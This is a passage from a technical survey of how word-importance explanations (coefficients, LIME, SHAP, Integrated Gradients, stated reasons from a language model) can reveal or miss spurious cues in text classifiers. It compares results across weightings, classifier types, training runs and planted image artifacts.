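Horn, Arras and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring text datasets by visualizing relevant words*, argue against using the coefficients of a TF-IDF model to describe a class. The classifier may have a large coefficient for a word that clearly identifies the class but occurs in very few of its texts, and such a word isn't representative. They therefore multiply each text's TF-IDF values by the coefficients and add up the results over all texts that belong to the class:

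$$r_c(j)=\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\left(\lambda_{cj}x_{ij}+\frac{\beta_c}{T}\right)$$

Here $y_i$ is the true class of text $i$, $\beta_c$ is the intercept for class $c$ and $T$ is the size of the vocabulary. The intercept adds the same amount to every word, so it doesn't affect the ranking, which orders words by the sum of their exact contributions.

One test used 10,000 paragraphs from research papers about ten types of cancer and a linear support vector machine that identified the type with 95% accuracy. Adding up the TF-IDF values without the coefficients put "patients" among the top words for lung cancer. The word occurs often in some paragraphs and is only moderately common across the collection, but papers on every type of cancer use it. Including the coefficients helped, but "patients" still ranked fairly high because its large TF-IDF values made up for its small coefficient.

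With several classes, a word can contribute to one class's score without affecting the decision. If "patients" had the same small coefficient for all ten types of cancer, it would add the same amount to every score and never change the predicted type. Subtracting each word's average coefficient over the classes before calculating its contribution would remove "patients" from the list.

Horn and colleagues want to know what the texts in a class are about, and a rare word with a large coefficient is misleading for that purpose. But a developer searching for spurious cues would want to find a large coefficient for the name of someone who wrote five posts, even though the name has little to do with atheism. The summed contributions give a fair picture of the cues that affect many texts. To find cues that affect only a few, it makes sense to also look at the largest average contributions, including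 those of words that a minimum count would normally exclude.

### Accuracy as a guide to the weighting

Recent work by Sheridan and colleagues connects TF-IDF to Fisher's exact test, which here tests whether a word is more concentrated in one text than chance would explain. This gives TF-IDF a clearer statistical meaning, but one unrelated to classes. The TF-IDF value approaches the negative logarithm of the test's p-value as the collection grows, provided that all texts have the same length and any text containing the word consists of nothing else. In a more realistic example, where the word makes up 25 of a text's 100 words, the negative logarithm is 5.5 and the TF-IDF value is 40.2. A high value therefore suggests that a word is unusually concentrated in a text, whether it is a theological term or a name in a signature.

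Ahmed, Sheridan and colleagues (2026), in *Common TF-IDF variants arise as key components in the test statistic*, derive a test for burstiness, the tendency of some words to occur repeatedly in a few texts and not at all in most. They turn the test statistic, which has two variants of TF-IDF as components, into a new weighting. With a naive Bayes classifier on the 20 Newsgroups collection, the new weighting reached an accuracy of 0.80, against 0.81 for TF-IDF. On a collection of Reuters news stories, both reached 0.94.

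The totals hide large differences between newsgroups:

| Newsgroup | F1 with TF-IDF | F1 with the new weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Windows | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Cryptography | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| General religion | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Atheism | 0.82 | 0.78 |

The classifier found 10% of the posts about Windows with TF-IDF and 45% with the new weighting. For the general religion group, the share fell from 66% to 35%. The two versions clearly use words differently in these groups, although a developer would have almost no reason to prefer one based on overall accuracy. Similar accuracy is therefore no evidence that two weightings lead to the same reliance on spurious cues.

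Sometimes the weighting affects accuracy a great deal. *Data Mining of Causal Relations from Text* (2015), which analyses reports on accidents at sea, found that a linear support vector machine reached an F1 of only 46% on validation data with TF-IDF but more than 70% with raw counts. Two other classifiers gained much less from using raw counts. The choice of weighting is still relevant, as Sheridan and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which simple classifiers on TF-IDF values remained competitive with transformers on some specialised texts while needing fewer resources.

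Few studies directly compare explanations of the same classifier trained with different weightings. Lopardo and Garreau make a similar comparison, but they keep the weighting fixed and change the explanation method. A direct test would train one kind of linear model on raw counts and on TF-IDF values, tune the penalty separately for each, and compare how much known cues such as headers and names contribute. If the penalty argument is right, names will contribute more under TF-IDF, but how much more in real collections is an open question.

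## How the classifier and the training run change the words that are shown

Term weighting can change a word list even when the kind of classifier stays the same. Developers often have to choose between different kinds, such as a linear model and a fine-tuned transformer. If "Posting" is near the top of the linear model's list and missing from the transformer's, there are at least four possible reasons:

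- The classifiers have learned different functions, so deleting "Posting" changes the predictions of one and not the other.
- The training runs differ. The random seed affects the order in which a classifier sees the examples, and the data split determines which examples it sees at all.
- The classifiers read different units. A linear model has no coefficient for a word outside its vocabulary, and a transformer may split "Posting" into fragments.
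- The lists come from different explanation methods.

The only reason to prefer one classifier over the other is a difference between the functions they learned, and even that difference may disappear when the developer retrains both.

### Different classifiers on the same review

Lai, Cai and Tan (2019), in *Many Faces of Feature Importance*, trained several kinds of classifier on the same texts and compared the words that each ranked highest in a given text. They used linear support vector machines (SVMs), XGBoost (which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones), BERT, and an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes a text word by word. The tasks were to judge the sentiment of Yelp reviews and of single sentences from film reviews, and to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. BERT was the most accurate on all three (95.5%, 92.2% and 90.9%),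 while the SVM reached 92.3%, 80.8% and 86.3%.

They started with each classifier's built-in scores. For the SVM, the score is the size of a word's coefficient, and for XGBoost it is how much the training error falls when a tree splits on the word. For the two neural networks, it is the attention weight, which sets how much each word contributes to the vector that the network classifies. The table gives the overlap between two top-ten word lists on Yelp reviews (shared words divided by all distinct words on the two lists). The last column converts this into an approximate number of shared words.

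| Pair of classifiers | Overlap | Shared words out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Two SVMs with different penalties | 0.76 | 8.6 |
| SVM and XGBoost | 0.38 | 5.5 |
| SVM and LSTM | 0.26 | 4.1 |
| LSTM and BERT | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| XGBoost and LSTM | 0.19 | 3.2 |
| SVM and BERT | 0.18 | 3.1 |
| XGBoost and BERT | 0.14 | 2.5 |

For comparison, two random lists of ten words from a review with 80 distinct words would share 1.25 words on average. The SVM's and XGBoost's lists are more similar to each other than either is to a neural network's, but the two networks' lists aren't very similar to each other either.

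Shorter lists didn't overlap much more, so even the most important word often differed between classifiers. Two classifiers didn't reliably share more words when they predicted the same class, and on the hotel reviews they sometimes shared fewer. Longer texts generally had less overlap, probably because they contain more words to choose from.

The 0.18 for the SVM and BERT compares coefficients with attention weights, which are different quantities, so it does not measure how differently the two models behave. The attention weights also depend on further choices. Lai, Cai and Tan's *Supplementary Material for Many Faces of Feature Importance* takes them from a marker at the end of the text, while another version of the paper takes them from a marker at the start.

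Using one explanation method for all the classifiers removes this problem. When Lai and colleagues used LIME, the SVM and the LSTM shared more words than with built-in scores, for every list length and on all three tasks. SHAP also tended to raise the overlap, though less. The SVM and XGBoost still resembled each other most, whichever method they used.

In the word lists printed for one review of a burrito restaurant, the SVM and BERT share only "quick" when built-in scores select the words, and "fresh", "favorite" and "and" when LIME does. The SVM's built-in and LIME lists have only five words in common, so changing the method replaced half of the list without any change to the classifier.

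### What a shared method can hide

Lai and colleagues think LIME makes classifiers look more alike because it depends only on their predictions, not their internal workings. If so, the extra agreement is an improvement, since someone checking whether a classifier relies on a cue cares about its predictions. But LIME also fits a linear model to every classifier, which can hide real differences in how classifiers combine words.

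Suppose classifier A raises the probability of atheism by 0.3 if a post contains "posting" and by another 0.3 if it contains "host". Classifier B raises it by 0.6 if both words are present and otherwise ignores them. In a post with both words, Shapley values based on deletion give each word a score of 0.3 for both classifiers. LIME also gives the two classifiers the same scores if it keeps each word half the time and weights its samples equally. Yet deleting "host" lowers A's probability by 0.3 and B's by 0.6. On a web page that contains "host" but not "posting", only A wrongly raises the probability of atheism.

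Using the same explanation method for both classifiers is less likely to hide a cue that only one of them uses. The deletion-based Shapley value of a word the classifier ignores is zero, and the simulated reader in Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment could usually pick the better of two random forests from LIME's explanations. The method is more likely to hide the cue when both classifiers use it in different ways, or when the estimates are poor.

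The estimates of word importance may have been poor. The SVM outputs only a class, so Lai and colleagues gave LIME a probability of 0.999 or 0.001. A word then affects the fit only if deleting it, along with other words, changes the predicted class. In a very positive review, most of the shortened texts stay positive, which leaves LIME with little information about which words matter. They also used only 1,000 shortened texts per review, a fifth of the default number. They used a different SHAP approximation for each kind of classifier, so the SHAP explanations did not really come from the same method. BERT's SHAP lists overlapped with its other lists hardly more than random lists would.

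These comparisons all use word lists for single texts. A list for a whole class averages over many texts, so the lists from two classifiers might be more similar. But the important words varied more from text to text for the neural networks than for the SVM and XGBoost, so a short class list would leave out more of what a network uses.

### A hundred runs of one classifier

Lai and colleagues compared one trained classifier of each kind, which leaves open how much a list would change if they trained the same kind again. Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Classes through Stable Word Attributions*, trained one kind 100 times. It was XLM-R, a multilingual transformer, and it sorted English web pages into eight classes, such as narrative (which includes news and sport), opinion and how-to instructions. Their method, SACX, has five steps:

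1. Split 38,760 texts at random, with two thirds for training and one third held out. Give XLM-R a new random output layer and train it.
2. Explain the held-out texts that the classifier gets right, using Integrated Gradients. Scale the scores so that each text has the same total size.
3. Keep the 20 highest-scoring words of each text, and average each word's scores for each class.
4. Repeat the first three steps 100 times, and discard every word that made the selection in fewer than 70% of the runs. Also discard words found in fewer than five texts.
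5. Rank the remaining words by their average score.

The filter changes the lists almost completely. Without it, the ten highest-ranked words for informational description include "lollies", "verdant", "gerald" and "exaggerating". Nine of the ten were selected in only one run, and the tenth, "colin", in three. "Abstract", an obvious sign of a research paper, was selected in 98% of runs but ranked only 45th. To collect 100 stable words for a class, Rönnqvist and colleagues had to go down to rank 22,940 on average, and to rank 67,859 for one class. They found no stable words for spoken texts, which the classifier recognised poorly and inconsistently (mean F1 of 26%, standard deviation of 23 points).

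The figure of 22,940 overstates how bad a single list is. The unfiltered list pools the candidates from all 100 runs, so more runs would make it longer. It also ranks words by their average score, which favours rare words. A word found in only one text is in the held-out third in only about 33 of the 100 runs, so it would fail the 70% threshold even if every run treated it identically. But sampling doesn't explain a frequency of one in 100. Unless XLM-R usually misclassified the texts with "lollies", most of the runs that could have selected the word must have left it out.

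A linear SVM trained on the same splits produced more stable word lists. Its top 100 filtered words were selected in 92.2% of runs on average, compared with 74.0% for XLM-R. This is expected because a linear SVM has a single best solution for a given training set, so only the split can change it, while XLM-R also depends on the seed. XLM-R was somewhat more accurate, with a mean F1 of 68.4% compared with 65.0% for the SVM.

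The two percentages aren't strictly comparable. The SVM's candidates were the 1,000 words with the largest positive coefficients for each class, so they didn't have to appear in a held-out text. Its vocabulary excluded words found in fewer than 0.05% of the texts (about 13 training texts). Its words also had to recur in only 60% of runs. The SVM is probably steadier, but these differences in procedure explain part of the 18-point gap.

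### Two stable lists that still disagree

The two classifiers' lists still mostly differ after unstable words are removed. Rönnqvist and colleagues print the top 15 words for each class. In the seven classes for which XLM-R has stable words, the lists share only 25 of 105 words. The table shows the first six words for three of the classes.

| Class | XLM-R | Linear SVM | Shared in top 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
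| Interactive discussion | faq, question, answer, forum, answers, thread | answers, resolved, forum, quote, question, thread | 8 |
| Opinion | review, weblog, psalm, feminist, tips, blog | review, allah, truly, and, relationship, blog | 3 |
| Narrative | bundesliga, afp, nba, ufc, blog, playoffs | said, we, according, comments, says, it | 0 |

In the lists for narrative, XLM-R's words include the names of leagues and agencies, and the SVM's include words reporters use to attribute quotations. The two classifiers may recognise news by these different cues, but the lists can't establish this because they were produced by methods that favour different words. The SVM's words come from coefficients on TF-IDF values, and XLM-R's come from averaged Integrated Gradients scores.

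The units also differ, because XLM-R processes fragments of words and a developer has to combine their scores. SACX gives a word the highest score of any of its fragments, whereas Lai and colleagues add up BERT's attention to the fragments. If a transformer split "posting" into "post" with a score of 0.12 and "ing" with 0.08, and kept "host" whole with a score of 0.15, adding would put "posting" first and taking the maximum would put "host" first. Adding favours long and unusual words, including many names and pieces of metadata, because they tend to have more fragments.

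Rönnqvist and colleagues see it as an advantage that SACX's lists contain more content words than the SVM's. Proper nouns make up 14% of SACX's keywords, compared with 6% for the SVM, and function words 12%, compared with 16%. Content words are useful to a linguist, but names such as "zlatan" (a footballer) or "wordpress" (blogging software) may also be spurious cues, so a list with more of them could mean a better explanation or a worse classifier.

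The lists also differed in how well they separated the classes. About 83% of XLM-R's keywords and 91% of the SVM's belonged to only one class, compared with 30% for a third list, which used average TF-IDF values and no classifier. Another measure compares how often a class's keywords occur inside and outside the class. On this measure, the third list scored 43.9%, almost the same as SACX (44.3%) and better than the SVM (39.9%). Keywords can therefore score well on such a measure even when no classifier relies on them.

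More importantly for this question, the stability filter can discard words that a particular classifier relies on. A cue like "Posting", which occurs in a fifth of the texts, would probably pass because nearly every run would learn it. A cue that only one run in ten learns would be discarded, however heavily that run relies on it. The filtered list therefore describes what a training procedure usually produces, which may differ from the one classifier a developer is going to use.

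### Whether the runs really differ

Unstable lists could mean that the explanations are noisy or that each run learns something different. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) tests this more directly by comparing pairs of transformers that differ only in the random starting values of the layers on top of the pretrained network. It covers four datasets and four transformers, uses only texts for which both classifiers predict the same class, and compares the top quarter of the words. It also compares each trained classifier with a copy whose top layers are random and untrained.

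| Explanation method | Overlap of two trained classifiers | Overlap of a trained and an untrained one |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Gradient averaged over noisy copies of the text | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| SHAP | 0.65 | 0.29 |

Two random selections of a quarter of the words would overlap by about 0.14. With SHAP, two trained classifiers share nearly four fifths of their top words, while a trained and an untrained classifier share far fewer, so the lists reflect something that training produced. When words are ranked by the size of the gradient, training makes no difference to the overlap on average. The trained and untrained classifiers are built on the same pretrained network, and the gradient scores may mostly describe that network. Two classifiers with similar gradient lists could therefore have learned different things about the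 classes.

The paper calls the two trained classifiers almost functionally equivalent because they agree on the great majority of test texts. Those texts were unaltered, so the agreement doesn't show whether the classifiers rely on the same words, which depends on how their predictions change when a text changes. Integrated Gradients gives identical functions identical scores, so different scores prove that the functions differ somewhere. They may differ only on the artificial inputs between the blank baseline and the text, which don't correspond to any text a user could write. Deleting the word whose scores differ and rerunning both classifiers would show whether the difference affects predictions on real texts.

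There is good reason to think that the training run sometimes changes the words that are shown. Rönnqvist and colleagues cite experiments in which McCoy and colleagues trained BERT repeatedly on natural language inference. Test accuracy was consistent across runs, but the models generalised very differently to a related task, depending on the random starting values and the order of the examples.

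Redundant words make such differences likely. If two header words always occur together, one run can learn to rely on the first and another on the second, with no difference in accuracy. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that when features are correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at the same time. If the runs rely on different words, a ranking that stays the same must either misdescribe some runs or leave the two words unordered. In the paper's experiment with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, trained on film-review sentences with five seeds, the order of 14.5% of word pairs was unstable. The percentage was the same after three passes over the data as after one, so stopping early did not cause the instability. Adding random noise to the network's parameters, which changed them much more than training did, made 88% of the pairs unstable.

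The 14.5% figure suggests much less instability than the SACX lists do. The DistilBERT runs all used the same training sentences and ranked words within short texts, while the 100 XLM-R runs also differed in training data and pooled every rare word from thousands of web pages. How unstable explanations appear depends heavily on which training differences and which words a researcher counts.

*Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) separates the seed's effect on explanations from most other causes. For each dataset, it trains 200 copies of RoBERTa (for English) or CamemBERT (for French) with identical settings and different seeds. It then keeps only the copies whose accuracy doesn't differ significantly, and only the texts for which they all predict the same class. The explanation method, layer-wise relevance propagation, passes the output back through the network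 to the words and uses no random sampling, so any disagreement between two explanations of the same text must come from the trained networks.

### How large a difference between classifiers has to be

If two runs of the same classifier give different lists, a difference between the lists of a transformer and a linear model means little until one knows how large the usual difference between runs is. Let $J_{AA}$ be the average overlap between two runs of classifier type A, $J_{BB}$ the same for type B, and $J_{AB}$ the average overlap between a run of A and a run of B. A simple measure of the difference due to the type is

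$$\Delta=\frac{J_{AA}+J_{BB}}{2}-J_{AB}$$

If runs of a transformer overlap by 0.65 and runs of an SVM by 0.90, an overlap of 0.70 between the two types would give $\Delta=0.075$, little more than the usual variation. An overlap of 0.18, the figure for the SVM and BERT on Yelp reviews, would give about 0.6. The real gap between SVMs and BERT is therefore probably larger than the variation between runs, but Lai and colleagues didn't repeat the training, and their figure also reflects the difference between coefficients and attention weights. All the lists in such a comparison should come from the same texts and the same explanation method.

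One can count the runs in which a particular suspicious word appears on the list. If "Posting" is in the top 20 in all five runs of A and none of the five runs of B, the probability of that split by chance is 1 in 252. With two runs of each, the probability of the equivalent split is 1 in 6, which is weak evidence. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025), which looks for words that make exam questions unfairly hard for some groups of students, trained each of its two models a second time with a different seed. Two runs can reveal that a word is unstable but are too few to show that it is stable.

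A developer can learn from repeated training which type of classifier tends to rely on a cue, but not which of two finished classifiers does. If nobody will retrain the two classifiers, the variation between training runs doesn't matter, and the developer needs to know whether each list correctly describes the classifier it came from. Running LIME several times on the same classifier would at least show how much of a list is due to LIME's random sampling.

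### A classifier designed for clearer explanations

One response to unreliable lists is to build a classifier that is easier to explain. Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *B-cos LM*, modify transformers such as BERT so that the output is exactly the sum of one contribution per word or fragment. They remove the constants that an ordinary network adds at each layer, and replace each multiplication of an input $x$ by weights $w$ with

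$$\hat w^{\top}x\cdot\left|\cos(x,\hat w)\right|^{B-1}$$

where $\hat w$ is $w$ scaled to length one. The extra factor shrinks the result unless the input points in nearly the same direction as the weights. At $B=1$ it has no effect, and a larger $B$ makes the network respond to fewer, more specific patterns.

The explanations improved. When Wang and colleagues masked the highest-scoring words in news articles, the modified BERT's probability for its original answer fell by 64 points on average. It fell by 58 points when they used LIME's scores for the same classifier. On a collection of posts labelled for hate speech, the drop was 60 points, compared with 45 for the next-best method. Five annotators also found the explanations easier to understand. However, the modified BERT was slightly less accurate on most tasks, and its accuracy fell by 4.2 points on IMDB reviews.

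The modified classifiers also seem to have relied more on a spurious cue. In the hate-speech data, Wang and colleagues looked at posts containing the word "black":

| Source of the labels | Share of these posts labelled toxic |
|---|---|
| Human annotators | 49.0% |
| Ordinary BERT | 52.9% |
| Modified BERT, $B=1$ | 59.8% |
| Modified BERT, $B=1.5$ | 56.9% |
| Modified BERT, $B=2.5$ | 73.5% |

The evidence is strong only for the largest $B$. If the set had 102 posts, which fits the percentages, the version with $B=1.5$, the setting in the main experiments, labelled only four more posts toxic than ordinary BERT did. The version with $B=2.5$ labelled 21 more, but it also called posts of every kind toxic too often, so not all of the increase is due to the word "black".

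All three modified versions wrongly gave a toxic label to a post complaining that Americans are racist. Wang and colleagues tested directly whether the versions relied on the word "blacks" in this post by replacing it with "whites" and changing nothing else. The classifier's confidence that the post was toxic fell from 70% to 54% at $B=1$, from 93% to 9% at $B=1.5$, and from 99.7% to 7% at $B=2.5$. One post can't show how common this reliance is, but here all three versions clearly relied on the word, and those with a larger $B$ relied on it much more.

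A larger $B$ also concentrates the scores on fewer words, which makes the explanations look tidier. They were tidiest at $B=2.5$, but masking the top words then lowered the probability by only 27 points, compared with 60 at $B=1.5$. A short list therefore doesn't show that the classifier is sound, or even that the explanation is faithful. Wang and colleagues point out that better explanations make spurious cues easier to find and remove. This is true as long as someone checks the explanations for such cues. But a list from the modified network can't replace one from ordinary BERT, because the modification changes what the network learns.

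### Reasons that a language model states

A large language model can classify a text when prompted and explain its answer in ordinary sentences, so nobody has to compute attribution scores. People could then compare its stated reasons with the word list of a simpler classifier. Patil (2025) made this comparison for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*.

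Patil trained logistic regressions and linear SVMs on TF-IDF values for three tasks. For each text, Patil took the five words that contributed most to the linear classifier's predicted class and the five that counted most against it, and checked how many of them DeepSeek-R1 mentioned in its reasons. The table gives the results with logistic regression, first for texts that DeepSeek-R1 classified correctly and then for those it got wrong.

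| Texts | Supporting words mentioned (right / wrong answers) | Opposing words mentioned (right / wrong answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Short descriptions of companies, films and so on | 52% / 30% | 12% / 21% |
| News articles | 53% / 47% | 15% / 25% |
| Film reviews | 28% / 21% | 13% / 20% |

The pattern was the same for SVMs and for lists of three or seven words. Patil takes this as a sign that the reasons follow the evidence in the text and aren't made up.

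A simpler explanation is that a language model explaining its answer lists words that support it. If the linear classifier is usually right, it will tend to disagree with DeepSeek-R1 when DeepSeek-R1 is wrong, and the words that support DeepSeek-R1's answer will then count against the linear classifier's. The asymmetry would appear even if DeepSeek-R1 had reached its answer in some other way and found the words afterwards.

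Patil also had DeepSeek-R1 classify the news articles again with some words deleted. It was right 85.4% of the time with random words removed, 84.8% with the supporting words removed, and 87.7% with the opposing words removed. The words do affect the model, but the supporting words matter surprisingly little. Removing them turned 276 correct answers into errors and 230 errors into correct answers. The opposing words might have a larger effect only because removing them pushes DeepSeek-R1 towards the answer of a linear classifier that is more often right on these articles.

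Patil says the comparison doesn't measure faithfulness to the language model. It would be particularly unhelpful for finding spurious cues. If a linear classifier relies on "Posting" and DeepSeek-R1 doesn't mention the word, the language model may have ignored it or used it without mentioning it. The preprocessing also removes stop words, so the comparison can't cover words like "my" in the fake hotel reviews.

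## When explanations miss a cue or report one that is not used

If an explanation of a classifier doesn't list the word "Posting", either the classifier ignores the word or the explanation missed it. An explanation method's miss rate is the share of the cues a classifier relies on that the method doesn't show. Its false alarm rate is the share of unused cues that it does show.

Both rates depend on the length of the list, because a longer list misses fewer cues but raises more false alarms. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) shows a similar tradeoff in classifiers that combine an image with a text, although it scores the image and the text instead of single words. At a strict threshold, the method flagged 73.8% of the cases with a planted text cue and raised no false alarms. At a looser threshold, it flagged 81.0%, with false alarm rates of 4.4% and 6.7% on the two datasets.

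A comparison of two classifiers needs both rates for each classifier. Suppose "posting" is on the list of classifier A but not on that of classifier B. Write $m$ for the miss rate and $a$ for the false alarm rate. The lists then multiply the odds that each classifier relies on the word by

$$\text{A: }\ \frac{1-m_A}{a_A}\qquad\qquad \text{B: }\ \frac{m_B}{1-a_B}$$

Suppose each classifier was equally likely to rely on the word, and the word appears in A's list but not in B's. If the method misses 5% of used cues and reports 5% of unused ones for both classifiers, the probability of reliance is 95% for A and 5% for B. If the method instead misses 60% of the used cues in classifiers like B, the probability for B rises to 39%. If it reports half of the unused cues in classifiers like A, the probability for A falls to 66%. A method that works well on linear models but misses many cues in transformers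 would therefore make transformers seem not to rely on spurious cues even when they do.

### Two interchangeable words

Even when an explanation is exact, it can be unclear what counts as a miss. For example, a classifier might give atheism a probability of 1 if a post contains "posting" or "host" and 0 otherwise. If a post contains both words, deleting either one leaves the probability at 1, but deleting both lowers it to 0. With $z_1$ and $z_2$ equal to 1 when the respective words are present and 0 when they are absent, the output is $z_1+z_2-z_1z_2$.

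In the Shapley calculation, whichever word is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each word comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of one half.

LIME's scores take a little more work. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that LIME's explanation of a sum of functions is the sum of its explanations, so we can explain the three terms separately. The first term gives "posting" a score of 1, and the second gives "host" a score of 1. In a long text, the product $z_1z_2$ gives each of the two words a score of about

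$$r=\frac{\alpha_2-\alpha_3}{\alpha_1-\alpha_2}$$

where $\alpha_p$ is the average weight of LIME's samples, counting a sample as zero unless $p$ particular words all survived in it. With equal weights, $\alpha_p$ is about $1/(p+1)$ and $r$ is one half. At the default bandwidth, $r$ is about 0.63. Each word's score for the whole classifier is $1-r$.

| Method | "posting" | "host" |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting one word at a time | 0 | 0 |
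| Gradient at the text itself | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zero | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| LIME, equal weights | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| LIME, default bandwidth | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Anchors | one of the two words, picked arbitrarily | |

(The two gradient methods need a smooth classifier, so their rows assume a network that computes the same formula for values between 0 and 1.)

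The zeros correctly describe what happens when somebody deletes "posting" from this post, but they do not show that the classifier relies on header words. In another post that contains only "host", deleting that word would change the probability from 1 to 0.

The usual measures of faithfulness also give conflicting results here. Sarpong and Commey distinguish comprehensiveness, the drop in the prediction after removing the top-ranked words, from sufficiency, the drop after removing everything else. If an explanation ranks "posting" first, the prediction stays the same whether that word is removed or is the only one kept, so the explanation looks useless by comprehensiveness but perfect by sufficiency.

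The problem gets worse with more interchangeable words. If a post contains ten header words and any one of them is enough for the classifier, each has a Shapley value of only 0.1. If a second classifier relied on "posting" alone, that word would have a Shapley value of 1. The first classifier would seem to rely much less on spurious cues, even though deleting "posting" would fix the second and leave the first unchanged.

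### How LIME's bandwidth changes a score

A narrower bandwidth gives more weight to samples that have lost few words. Those samples usually still contain both header words, so the scores shrink towards zero, which is the effect of deleting one word from the complete text. A wider bandwidth gives more weight to samples that have lost most of their words, in which a single header word often determines the prediction.

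The bandwidth can even change the sign of a word's score, as it did for "came" in Mardaoui and Garreau's experiment. A simple interaction between two words is enough to cause this. Suppose one word raises the probability by 0.20 when a second word is absent and lowers it by 0.08 when the second word is present. The first word's LIME score in a long text is then $0.20-0.28\,r$.

| Bandwidth $\nu$ | $r$ | Score of each interchangeable word | Score of the word with two effects |
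|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| 0.25 (default) | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| Very large | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.06 |

At the default setting, the explanation counts the last word towards the class, yet deleting it from this text would raise the probability of that class by 0.08. A class word list that separates positive from negative scores would wrongly place the word among the positive ones.

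Using the same bandwidth for both classifiers doesn't solve this. If a classifier's output is a sum of word effects, as in a linear model on raw counts, LIME recovers those effects at any bandwidth. A transformer's output can depend on many combinations of words, and LIME's scores then depend heavily on the bandwidth. Running LIME at several bandwidths would at least show which scores change.

### Cues that are not words

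Some cues, such as the length of a post, never appear on a word list because they aren't words. If a classifier predicts atheism whenever a post has more than 200 words, deleting any single word from a 250-word post doesn't change the prediction. Shapley values divide the credit equally, so each of the 250 words gets 0.004. Summing the scores by word puts "the" and "of" at the top of the class list, where a reader would probably take them for noise.

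The word lists also leave out word order. A classifier might predict one class when "but" comes before "good" and another when it comes after. Both words could then appear on the lists for both classes, and the lists would not show that the order of the words decides the class.

In natural language inference, a classifier might predict that one sentence follows from another whenever they contain the same words. It would then predict that "the dog chased the cat" follows from "the cat chased the dog". The important words would differ between sentence pairs, and a list of them for the whole class would again consist mostly of common words, so a reader could easily miss that the classifier relies on word overlap.

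Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, left overlap and grammatical cues out of their tests because they doubt that a person could recognise even a simple rule about grammar and position from a dozen highlighted words. A list of highlighted words with nothing suspicious in it is therefore no evidence against such cues, even if the method rarely misses word cues.

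### Planted artifacts in image classifiers

To measure misses and false alarms, researchers need classifiers whose cues they already know. The most cited attempt, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), used images. It added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a background blur to the training images of one class. The tasks were estimating age from hand X-rays, grading knee X-rays and recognising dog breeds.

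They measured each classifier's reliance on the artifact directly, using a spurious score. The score is the probability that the classifier switches to the artifact's class when the artifact is added to an image that lacked it and that the classifier had assigned to another class. They counted classifiers scoring above 0.85 as relying on the artifact and those below 0.1 as normal. The explanations came from four gradient methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (the gradient averaged over noisy copies of the image), Integrated Gradients, and Guided Backpropagation, which passes only positive values back through the network.

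Their detection measure compares the explanation of a tagged image with a map that highlights only the tag. One of their false alarm measures makes the same comparison for a classifier that ignores the tag. The maximum similarity is 1, and Adebayo and colleagues call values of 0.5 to 0.7 moderate. In each cell of the table, the first number is for the classifier that relies on the tag and the second is for the one that ignores it.

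| Method | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

A person comparing two classifiers needs the gap between their numbers, which is small for most methods and nearly disappears for the dogs. With the plain gradient, the classifier that ignored the tag even produced the more suspicious explanations. The first numbers don't show this on their own, where they look encouraging and Guided Backpropagation looks best.

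The methods did worse when the artifact was unknown. Adebayo and colleagues simulated this by explaining only images without the artifact, and none of the methods reliably identified the faulty classifier. For three of the four, the two classifiers' explanations did differ, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42. But a difference between explanations of an image without a tag can't identify the tag as the artifact. With the background blur, the methods did poorly even when the researchers knew what to look for.

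In a user study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a machine learning model before. Some saw SmoothGrad explanations, some saw the training images that most influenced the prediction, and some saw scores from TCAV, which measures how strongly a classifier responds to a concept the user defined in advance. A control group saw only predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

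| Shown with the predictions | Normal classifier, not warned | Normal classifier, warned | Faulty classifier, not warned | Faulty classifier, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Nothing | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

People who hadn't been warned about possible artifacts did not clearly reject the faulty classifier, whichever explanation method they saw. Among those who had been warned, only the TCAV group clearly rejected it. The influential images also lowered the rating of the normal classifier, so some of the caution was not caused by the artifact.

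Adebayo and colleagues tested only images and don't claim that their findings generalise to other kinds of data, such as text. A common word such as "Posting" is easier to detect than the hospital tag, because a class word list draws on many texts and some of them will contain it. Readers can also recognise it without a warning, as the newsgroup experiment showed. The unfavourable result is more relevant to a rare name, since the explained texts may not contain it. Text length and writing style have no location to highlight, so their closest equivalent is the blur.

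The false-alarm results are harder to apply to text. A tag is a sharp, high-contrast shape, and some gradient methods may highlight such shapes whatever the classifier does. Words have no visual contrast, though a method could favour certain words for other reasons. The image study therefore shows that false alarms need measuring, but not how often they occur with text classifiers.

### Information that people cannot see

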